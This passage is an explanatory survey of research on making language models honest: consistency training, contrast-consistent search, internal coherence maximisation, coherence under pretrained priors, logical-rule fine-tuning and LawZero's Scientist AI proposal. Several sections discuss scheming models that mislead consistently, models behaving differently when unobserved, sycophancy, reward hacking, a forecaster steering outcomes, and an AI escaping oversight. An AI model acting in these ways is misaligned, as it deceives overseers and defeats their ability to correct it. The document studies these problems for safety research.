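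Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to protect models from becoming more sycophantic under consistency training. Averaged over the five answer-generating methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Most developers apply consistency training to instruction-tuned models, so they may see little of this problem, but those who apply it before instruction tuning could make a fault harder to remove.

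Africa and Mani suspect that consistency training suppresses faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. As a rough measure of this variation, they compared an 8B and a 70B model's answers to the same prompts. The answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

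If that is right, a fault could become harder to train away as models get better at it. The 70B models show some sign of this, since all ten runs with answer-generating methods increased reward hacking, by an average of 23 percentage points. But all ten runs reduced emergent misalignment, so not every fault becomes more stable in larger models.

Supporters of consistency training can accept most of this. Irpan and colleagues wrote before either study appeared, but their filter for harmful answers already guarded against copying faults. Africa himself supervised Gautam and Shah's *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, the work on prompt-triggered misbehaviour from the previous section. BCT suits that problem because the model behaves well without the prompt, so its answers without the prompt are worth copying.

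Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training, and retesting for faults afterwards. They did not test scheming models, which pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, but they expect scheming to be a coherent fault. BCT would have nothing to correct in a schemer that gives the same misleading answer with and without a cue.

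## Using logical consistency to find or train true answers

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat the answers it gives to clean prompts, including the wrong ones. Logical consistency instead relies on a rule that holds whatever the model says or its trainers believe. Exactly one of two opposite answers is true, such as "yes" and "no" to "Are cats mammals?" If few features inside a network follow this rule, searching for one that does might find the network's own estimate of what is true, without using labels or trusting its output.

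### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

1. Write each question as a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
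2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and do the same for the "No" activations. Without this step, the easiest difference to find would be which word the text ends with.
4. Train a probe p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), where σ is the sigmoid function and θ and b are the values that training adjusts.
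5. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and see whether the result is above 0.5.

The loss for each pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
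| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The loss includes a confidence term because a probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent. But the loss is the same for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 as for 0.1 and 0.9, so a probe that is right about everything gets the same loss as one that is wrong about everything. Training can therefore sort the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires labels. They also describe a way to identify the groups using conjunctions, since "A and B" is false whenever either part is false. This would detect a probe that reverses true and false, but not one that tracks some other coherent set of claims, like the consistent liar in the first section.

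The experiments used six models, all now several generations old, and ten datasets covering topics such as film reviews and common sense. Across the five models that had not already trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer over the other. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as the models' own answers were. A probe trained on the correct labels was right 83.7% of the time.

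Burns and colleagues then tried to make the models say false things by starting the prompt with questions answered wrongly. This didn't affect most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seem to have kept track of the truth while its answers got worse. However, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have confused the model. CCS also stayed accurate only on activations from the part of the network that reads the question. On activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

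None of these models was lying. In 2022, Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable way to test the method on models that lie, but they suggested lie detection as a good stress test for it.

### What else satisfies the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that logical consistency alone barely constrains the probe. The probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by outputting 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the question has the property and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

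A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Replacing any probe's output p with 1 − p for any selection of questions leaves the loss unchanged. (The theorem requires a small correction to the original loss, which penalises two high outputs more than two low ones, as the last two rows of the table show.) For 1,000 questions, that gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers with equal loss.

The theorems show that when CCS finds the truth, the loss can't be the reason. Something else has to favour the truth over the alternatives, much as a developer with perfect feedback still depends on the learner's prior. The theorems don't show that CCS will find a useless property, because a linear probe can only use what the activations make available, and a language model may have no direction for even numbers of letters. Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features other than truth would obey negation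 in a language model, and this can be tested.

Farquhar and colleagues tested it by adding distractions to prompts. They trained each type of probe from 50 random starting points. Most of the results they highlight come from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

- **Random words.** They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.
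- **A stated opinion.** They described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review.
- **An implied opinion.** In worked examples about the topics of texts, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The probes then had to classify a text on which she had not yet given an opinion. On texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give. They remained accurate on other topics.

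The last experiment is the most worrying for anyone hoping to find a model's own beliefs, because the probe behaves like a human simulator. The second is more ambiguous because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's opinion.

In all these experiments, a probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations did contain the right answer, but CCS picked out a more prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be about as coherent as the truth.

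### How much the consistency loss contributes

CCS succeeded on many datasets, but its consistency loss seems to contribute little to that success. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that doesn't use this loss. It takes the difference φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻) for each pair, finds the direction in which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and classifies each pair by which side of zero it falls on along that direction. This method reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

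Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, give some algebra that helps to explain this. The average in the last step of CCS is above 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), and this happens exactly when

θ·(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)) > 0.

Swapping "Yes" and "No" changes the sign of the left side, which reverses the answer. The final classification therefore respects negation for every θ, even a random one, as did the output with built-in negation in the section on architecture. The loss can only select among directions that are already consistent in this sense.

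Fry and colleagues compared several ways to choose the direction, averaging over five datasets and the activations of four models.

| How the direction was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| Top principal component | 73.1% |
| New objective, tuned with labels | 75.6% |
| Training on correct labels | 86.7% |

A random direction does much better than a coin toss, partly because each method gets the better of its two possible readings. The new objective is

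(λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m², with θ fixed at length 1.

Here σ_d² measures how far apart the two halves of a pair lie along the direction, and σ_m² measures how far their midpoint lies from zero. Minimising the objective favours directions that place the halves far apart and evenly on either side of zero. With λ = 0 only the separation counts, which gives the principal-component method. One value of λ gives directions similar to those of CCS, but other values were more accurate. Choosing the best value required labels, so this is not yet a better unsupervised method.

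Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, the outputs from one part of UnifiedQA looked very confident but were right 52.3% of the time, while those from another part clustered around 0.5 but were right 97.8% of the time.

### Removing the distractions

If a probe picks the most prominent difference between "Yes" and "No", one remedy is to remove the other prominent differences first. "Banana" creates such a difference even though it appears in both halves of its pair and should cancel out. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because models also represent combinations of features.

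Suppose one direction in the activations has the value 1 for "positive" with "banana" and for "negative" with "shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Subtracting the negative half of a pair from the positive half gives 2 for every banana pair and −2 for every shed pair. These differences average to zero over the whole dataset, so the normalisation in CCS does not remove them. A probe that reads this direction can therefore achieve a very low CCS loss without using any information about the films.

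Laurito and colleagues first sort the pairs into clusters with similar activations, using the average of each pair's two halves. Every pair contains one true and one false statement, so this average should contain little information about which is which. They then normalise each cluster separately. Within the banana cluster, the unwanted difference is always 2, so subtracting the cluster's averages removes it. The difference between true and false remains because it points one way for some pairs and the other way for the rest.

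On Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's stated opinion. A probe trained on labels reached 94% with random words and 85% with Alice's opinion. The principal-component method improved from 51% to 81% with random words but hardly changed with Alice's opinion (from 68% to 69%).

This is a good answer to the banana problem. Laurito and colleagues also found that stated opinions affected their probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. They could not reproduce the result with Alice's implied opinion about companies on any of three models, and CCS remained accurate on all three with or without clustering. Perhaps the tendency to track a simulated character depends on the model.

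But they don't claim to separate what a model knows from what it simulates. They asked Mistral-7B about claims that people often get wrong, with one of three introductions. CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt, 73% when they asked for a literal and careful reading, and 76% when they also attributed the answers to a Professor Smith. Cluster normalisation changed each figure by at most one percentage point. The prompt changes what the probe identifies as truth, so there is no distracting feature to remove.

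Correct labels don't remove this difficulty either. The directions that Lampinen and colleagues fitted using known facts could still reverse during a conversation, as the first section described. Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has labels for questions that people can't answer. Where labels do exist, they record what people think the model knows, which may differ from what it actually knows.

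### Internal coherence maximisation

The rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true captures only a small part of the information a language model contains about truth. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use more of this information to label a dataset, then fine-tune the model on the labels. They call the method internal coherence maximisation (ICM).

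The inputs are claims to mark "True" or "False", such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". ICM scores a complete set of labels D by

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to that label given the other examples in its prompt. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the labels seem to follow one idea that the model can recognise. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. The logical rules are that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be correct, and that A can't be better than B if B is better than A.

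One of the paper's examples has four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Logic requires one "True" in each opposing pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of them follow no common idea, because one endorses honesty and hacking and the other endorses lying and correct code. The other two are false, true, false, true and its reverse. CCS cannot choose between a set of answers and its reverse, because nothing connects the probe's output to the word "true". ICM has the model predict the words "True" and "False". The model has learned from its training text how people use these words, so it assigns a higher probability to false, true, false, true than to the reverse.

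Checking every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises, and if the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T declines as the search goes on. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 1 has a 90% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 46% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search recover from a poor start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

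The table compares Llama models fine-tuned on labels from different sources. The models had 8 billion weights for the first task and 70 billion for the others. The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two readings, both chosen using labels.

| Task | ICM | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
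| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

Wen and colleagues say they were initially very sceptical of these results, which are remarkable for a method that uses no correct labels. They repeated the runs with labels deleted from the files, and one member of the team reproduced the findings with separate code.

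They also used a version of ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, and then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. When scored by a stronger reward model, the assistant on average matched one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

ICM can only find ideas that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. This preference has no obvious connection to a poem's quality, and ICM did no better than guessing.

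Logic is secondary here too, and Wen and colleagues credit their success mainly to mutual predictability. But without the logical rules, the search can give every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. This nearly always happened in comparisons of two responses, but rarely on TruthfulQA, where removing the rules made the results only moderately worse.

It is harder to say whether ICM finds what a model believes. One check compared ICM's labels with correct labels that had been randomly corrupted until they were equally inaccurate. Models learned less from the corrupted labels, which suggests that ICM's errors are systematic and follow the model's own understanding. This is encouraging for honesty if that understanding is the model's view of what is true, but it could instead be the model's view of what people call true. Labels based on what people call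 true would be just as easy to predict from each other, and would match labels based on what the model thinks is true on sums and well-known misconceptions.

The blog task is a partial exception. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM was clearly not imitating them. But people often reveal their gender in what they write, so the model could have learned to predict gender from text that contained the answers. It would have no such text to learn from when reporting a fact that no one has ever written down.

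### Coherence under a pretrained model's prior

Wen and colleagues offered little theory to explain their results. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give one that treats coherence as a form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions so that a learner doesn't simply memorise its examples. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, … as

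χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The score χ is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all the answers together. It is zero or negative, and −χ is roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code suited to that model. So a coherent set of answers has a short description. ICM uses a closely related score, in which each answer depends on all the others, not only on earlier ones.

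In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on just one. The other 70% put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, with each of the four combinations at 17.5%. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, with a coherence of −1.74 against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

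The example also shows that coherence and accuracy can conflict. For a person chosen at random, answering "mayonnaise" twice is most likely to get both answers right, but each answer is right only 30% of the time, whereas "mustard" and "ketchup" are each right 35% of the time.

The case for coherence comes from a bound on how misleading a sample can be. Suppose someone checks a set of answers against N randomly chosen questions with known answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on those questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by no more than

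√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe has an accuracy within 32 percentage points of its accuracy on the sample. At 1,000 bits the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer constrains the accuracy. A better prior shortens the description of the right answers, which tightens the bound. The paper's main theorem is that, among penalties of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the right answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available prior.

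The theorem depends on several assumptions, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge most of them. It concerns a lower bound on accuracy for very unlucky samples, so another penalty might work better in ordinary cases. They didn't compare penalties in those cases. The definition of coherence assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of language models. The theorem also applies to learning from coherence together with some known answers, whereas ICM and similar methods optimise coherence alone. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the two are equivalent under certain conditions, because the pretrained model has already learned from its training examples, but they have only an informal argument for this.

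For honesty, the most important assumption is that the pretrained model resembles the source of right answers. A pretrained model imitates text written mostly by people. Where that text is mostly correct, true answers have short descriptions, so coherence should favour them. But a mistake that nearly everyone repeats also has a short description. On questions beyond human knowledge, a reporter that simulates people may well give more predictable answers than one that reports the truth.

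Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a coherent set of beliefs could be a conspiracy theory. They reply that most falsehoods that are coherent contradict the pretraining data and so start with a much lower score. This is plausible for conspiracy theories, but they leave open whether the data are enough to pick out a single best set of beliefs.

One of their experiments comes close to testing whether coherence can expose lies. GPT-5 wrote solutions to difficult maths problems, some honest and some under instructions to be incorrect but convincing. A far smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, then scored them. When the score was simply the solutions' probability, the deceptive ones scored higher. The researchers then scored groups of about five related solutions by how much more likely they were together than separately. The honest ones now scored higher, even though the smaller model was presumably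 too weak to follow the mathematics.

Qiu and colleagues explain that a false solution has to avoid certain true statements, so it fits badly with solutions to related problems. They also say that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful, but the coherent liar from the first section is a counterexample. GPT-5 was told to make convincing errors, not errors that agree with one another, and Qiu and colleagues note that deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training might look different. Still, telling a coherent false story about mathematics is difficult, and a check that makes lying harder could be useful even if it can't prove honesty.

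Pushing coherence too far can also lead to poor answers. Qiu and colleagues had a model with a billion weights repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school maths problems, using its other answers as context. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on new problems. But when each revision depended only on the current answers, the model sometimes settled into a narrow set of answers that were coherent but poor. Drawing half of the revisions from the original prompt prevented most of this.

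### Fine-tuning on logical rules

People can also supply some of the facts and use logic to infer others. Early systems did this outside the model. As *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes, BeliefBank stores a model's answers in a memory and uses a solver to flip those that conflict with the rest. A later system, ConCoRD, generates several candidate answers to each question and uses a second model to judge which are consistent with each other. Both leave the original model as inconsistent as before and need the extra components for every question.

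Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, put the rules into the training loss instead. Consider the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal. Let p be the probability the model gives to "a daffodil is a flower" and q the probability it gives to "a daffodil is mortal". Only one combination breaks the rule, a flower that isn't mortal. Treating the two as independent, the rule holds with probability 1 − p(1 − q), and the loss, called a semantic loss, is

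−log[1 − p(1 − q)].

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, the loss is −ln 0.46 = 0.78. Raising q to 0.95 reduces it to 0.05. Lowering p to 0.1 reduces it to 0.06, so the model can satisfy the rule almost as well by denying that a daffodil is a flower. The rule only links the two beliefs, so Calanzone and colleagues add the known fact to determine which way they move. The loss becomes −ln(pq), which starts at 1.02, falls to 0.16 if q rises to 0.95, and rises to 3.22 if p drops to 0.1.

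They trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million weights, on facts about 7 entities together with general rules. They tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 entities, including ones not in the training data. In the table, F1 combines the share of true facts that the model accepts with the share of its accepted facts that are true, and a perfect score is 1. Consistency is how often the model follows a rule when it accepts the rule's "if" part.

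| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Original model with ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned on the facts alone | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned on the facts and rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Fine-tuning on the facts alone failed because about 90% of them were false statements, so the model learned to reject nearly everything. In a fairer comparison, where both methods also got some examples of the conclusions, logical structure helped most when data was scarce. With 5% of the training facts, the version with rules still did better, with an F1 of 0.81 versus 0.72. With 10% the two were close, and with 75% ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead on F1 and equal on consistency.

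Calanzone and colleagues show that a model can apply rules to things that did not appear in training. The rules were the same in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to reason logically in general. The loss also doesn't measure whether the facts are true. If the training data listed daffodils as animals, the same procedure would teach the model that they breathe and move about.

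In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for making such constraints a standard part of training. They propose a general objective that scores a model's answers to several related inputs together and covers sycophancy, bias and factual contradiction as special cases. They prefer constraining behaviour to changing the architecture, partly because of the doubts about scale discussed earlier. Their case rests partly on the claim that a language model can check two answers for consistency more easily than it can produce consistent answers.

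A consistency constraint should allow for two contradictory statements both being false. Pres and colleagues suggest that when two statements contradict each other, the model should give them opposite verdicts. In their example, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and therefore rejects the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Both statements are false, because Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan and the feudal period was over. A rule that always required opposite verdicts would therefore force the model into an error. ICM's rule avoids this because it only rules out two different answers both being true.

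Pres and colleagues describe three ways to impose a constraint. Training can restrict its search to weights that satisfy the constraint, add a penalty for breaking it, or find the nearest set of outputs that satisfies it and move the model towards them. The first puts a hard constraint on the search, but it is weaker than a convolution's because the architecture still allows weights that break the rule, and later training could reach them. All three can also lead to empty consistency, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. Pres and colleagues propose combining them with ordinary training on correct answers or rewards for being helpful, which makes the method depend on people's judgement again.

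Pres and colleagues also apply consistency to what a model says about itself. If a model says it would refuse one request but not another, a developer can send it both requests and see whether it does. The model's behaviour then supplies the right answer, so no person has to know it in advance. This comes closer to testing honesty than checking a statement against its negation, because it compares what the model says with what it does rather than with its other statements. But training can remove a mismatch by changing either the description or the behaviour. And a model that acts differently when nobody is checking could describe its behaviour in tests perfectly and still mislead people about what it does elsewhere.

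## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no stake in its answers

Coherence methods work with a language model that has already learned to imitate people and, usually, to please them. Such a model may treat a claim as true only because people would call it true. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal, want to train a different kind of model from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called Scientist AI, and gives a formal argument that it would be safe.

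In the Scientist AI proposal, an honest predictor is calibrated and non-strategic, meaning its answers depend on its data and its prior, never on the effects those answers will have. Such a predictor can still be wrong. Its standard is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from updating the prior on all the data. The definition doesn't compare the predictor's answers with what the network represents internally, so a network could meet it and still contain information it doesn't report.

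Scientist AI is designed to avoid two ways a model might acquire goals that nobody chose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Bengio argued that a model trained to imitate people can inherit human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding a model for pleasing people gives it further goals. The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a given statement is true, rather than imitating people or trying to please them.

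### Following one claim through the system

Suppose a company's press release states that a new drug lowers blood pressure. A language model trained on the press release learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI first rewrites the text as a statement that is certainly true: "Company A stated in a press release in March 2026 that drug D lowers blood pressure." Bengio and colleagues call the company's statement a communication act and the rewriting contextualisation. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems enter the data as plain facts. Bengio (2025) called the same step "truthification" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

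Next, "drug D lowers blood pressure" becomes a latent variable, one whose value the data don't record and the Predictor has to estimate. The system must consider this variable whenever it tries to explain why the company made the claim. Suppose the Predictor gives the drug a 30% chance of working before it takes the press release into account. It expects the company to make the claim with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.6 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the press release raises the chance that the drug works to

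0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39.

If the claim came from a laboratory with nothing to gain, which would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, the chance that it is true would be 0.79. A thousand websites that copied the press release would add almost no evidence, because the press release already explains why they repeat the claim.

Another component, the Explainer, proposes other latent statements that might matter, such as "the company ran a properly randomised trial". The Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over the possibilities. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to a proper trial having taken place, and a probability of 0.58 to the drug working if there was one and 0.20 if there wasn't. The average is again 0.39. If its direct estimate were 0.60, the two answers would conflict, and training should penalise that. The Explainer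 doesn't have to be trustworthy. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the arguments of a powerful but untrusted prover.

Finally, ordinary program code called the Scaffold determines whether to release the estimate. It uses the Predictor as a Guardrail to compute the probability p of a harm specified by the designers, both if the system releases the estimate and if it releases nothing. The Scaffold withholds the estimate if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α.

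LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance of harm if that first estimate is released. If the chance of harm without an answer were 5%, releasing the estimate would raise the log-odds of harm by 2.1. For the drug, release might raise the chance of harm from 1% to 1.1%, a log-odds increase of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5 for the increase in log-odds, the Scaffold would release the drug estimate and withhold the toxin estimate.

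The Guardrail's estimates come from the same Predictor whose answers it checks. A Predictor that underestimated harm would disable the check on itself, so the safety argument depends on showing that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor.

### Training that takes no account of consequences

Contextualisation addresses the goals a model might copy from text, but goals could also come from the training signal. Forecasters can sometimes make their forecasts come true. LawZero illustrates this with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. If training rewarded a model when its released forecasts came true, it would also reward the model for making them come true.

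Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariance, meaning that training must never depend on the effects of a model's outputs after deployment. This forbids reinforcement learning from human approval or any other outcome in the world, as well as choosing between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release. It even forbids rewarding a Predictor for avoiding harm, since that would also give it a stake in what happens. Fornasiere and colleagues add that training can't use anticipated consequences either, as a system that plans ahead would.

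The Predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, but it learns from a fixed dataset. If the developers later observe the effects of a released answer, they can add those observations to the data for a new training run.

The formal definition uses ways of swapping possible futures. Let σ be a swap that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. One such swap turns every future coin toss from heads to tails and from tails to heads. For a Predictor Q, let σQ be the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the swapped version of it. There are three conditions, each of which must hold for every σ:

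- A Predictor is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q.
- A training loss J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q).
- A training process is consequence-invariant if it moves from σQ to σQ′ with the same probability as from Q to Q′.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior satisfies the first condition. They impose only the second and third on training, because a partly trained Predictor makes uneven mistakes and will almost certainly break the first.

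One of their examples shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a Predictor could stay accurate while driving the marker to position 5, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

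A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this. Swapping left and right preserves the prior, so the Predictor's forecasts at positions 3 and −3 must add up to 100%, whereas a Predictor steering towards 5 forecasts 75% at both. It could still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves that position where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also note that the definition imposes no constraint where the past already determines what will happen.

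A convolution has its symmetry at every setting of its weights. Consequence-invariance constrains only the training process, so the trained Predictor can still break the symmetry. If the starting weights favour neither side, consequence-invariant training is exactly as likely to produce a Predictor that steers towards 5 as one that steers towards −5, but this doesn't mean that either outcome is unlikely.

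A closer analogy is the dense network from the first section, which learns equally well from ordinary and scrambled images. This is a symmetry of the learner, but a network trained on ordinary images will still do badly on scrambled ones. Similarly, training that favours no particular future can produce a Predictor that favours one.

Real training probably won't satisfy the formal definition exactly. How gradient descent changes a network depends on which functions the weights can easily represent, and swapping futures can turn an easy function into a hard one. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to certify, and say they may eventually want a weaker version. Developers could also unintentionally select for consequences if they discard a Predictor because its forecasts caused trouble and then adjust the training method, though this selection is far weaker than in reinforcement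 learning.

### The safety bound

Consequence-invariant training could still produce a harmful Predictor, so Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability that it does. They choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers.

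They then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands. The Predictors in a band have about the same training loss J, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Some fraction of the randomly initialised Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the fraction in any band. At every step of training,

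probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the dangerous fraction is 10⁻¹² in a high-loss band, 10⁻⁹ in a middle band and 10⁻¹⁰ in a low-loss band, and training multiplies each by at most 1,000. Then R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and the bound is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If training currently has an 80% chance of being in the low-loss band and a 20% chance of being in the middle band, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the bound. The proof uses the same kind of weighted average. If training could multiply the fractions by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

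The theorem is therefore reassuring only to the extent that both numbers are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose Guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before severe harm resulted. If 1 in 100 Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that this figure is only an illustration.

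Assuming that errors are independent is misleading here, because many errors can share one cause. The consistent liar in the first section gets thousands of answers wrong through a single reversal. A Predictor that scaled down all its estimates of harm would likewise need only one fault rather than 10,000. If that fault took 50 bits to describe, a rough guess at its frequency would be 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, which is rare but far more common than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues require training to include questions about harm, so the fault would raise the loss. But that would only move the Predictor to a higher-loss band, and R_shell is the largest fraction in any band.

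An appendix replaces independence with geometry. Suppose Predictors in a band can deviate from the posterior in d independent directions, of which m matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, an average share m/d of the squared deviation falls in the harmful ones. The chance that this share reaches some larger value v is at most

exp{−(d/2) × [v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r))]}, where r = m/d.

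With invented values of d = 10⁹, m = 10⁴ and v = 0.01, the chance is below e^(−29,000,000). The advantage can disappear if a Predictor can change a great deal in the harmful directions without much effect on its loss.

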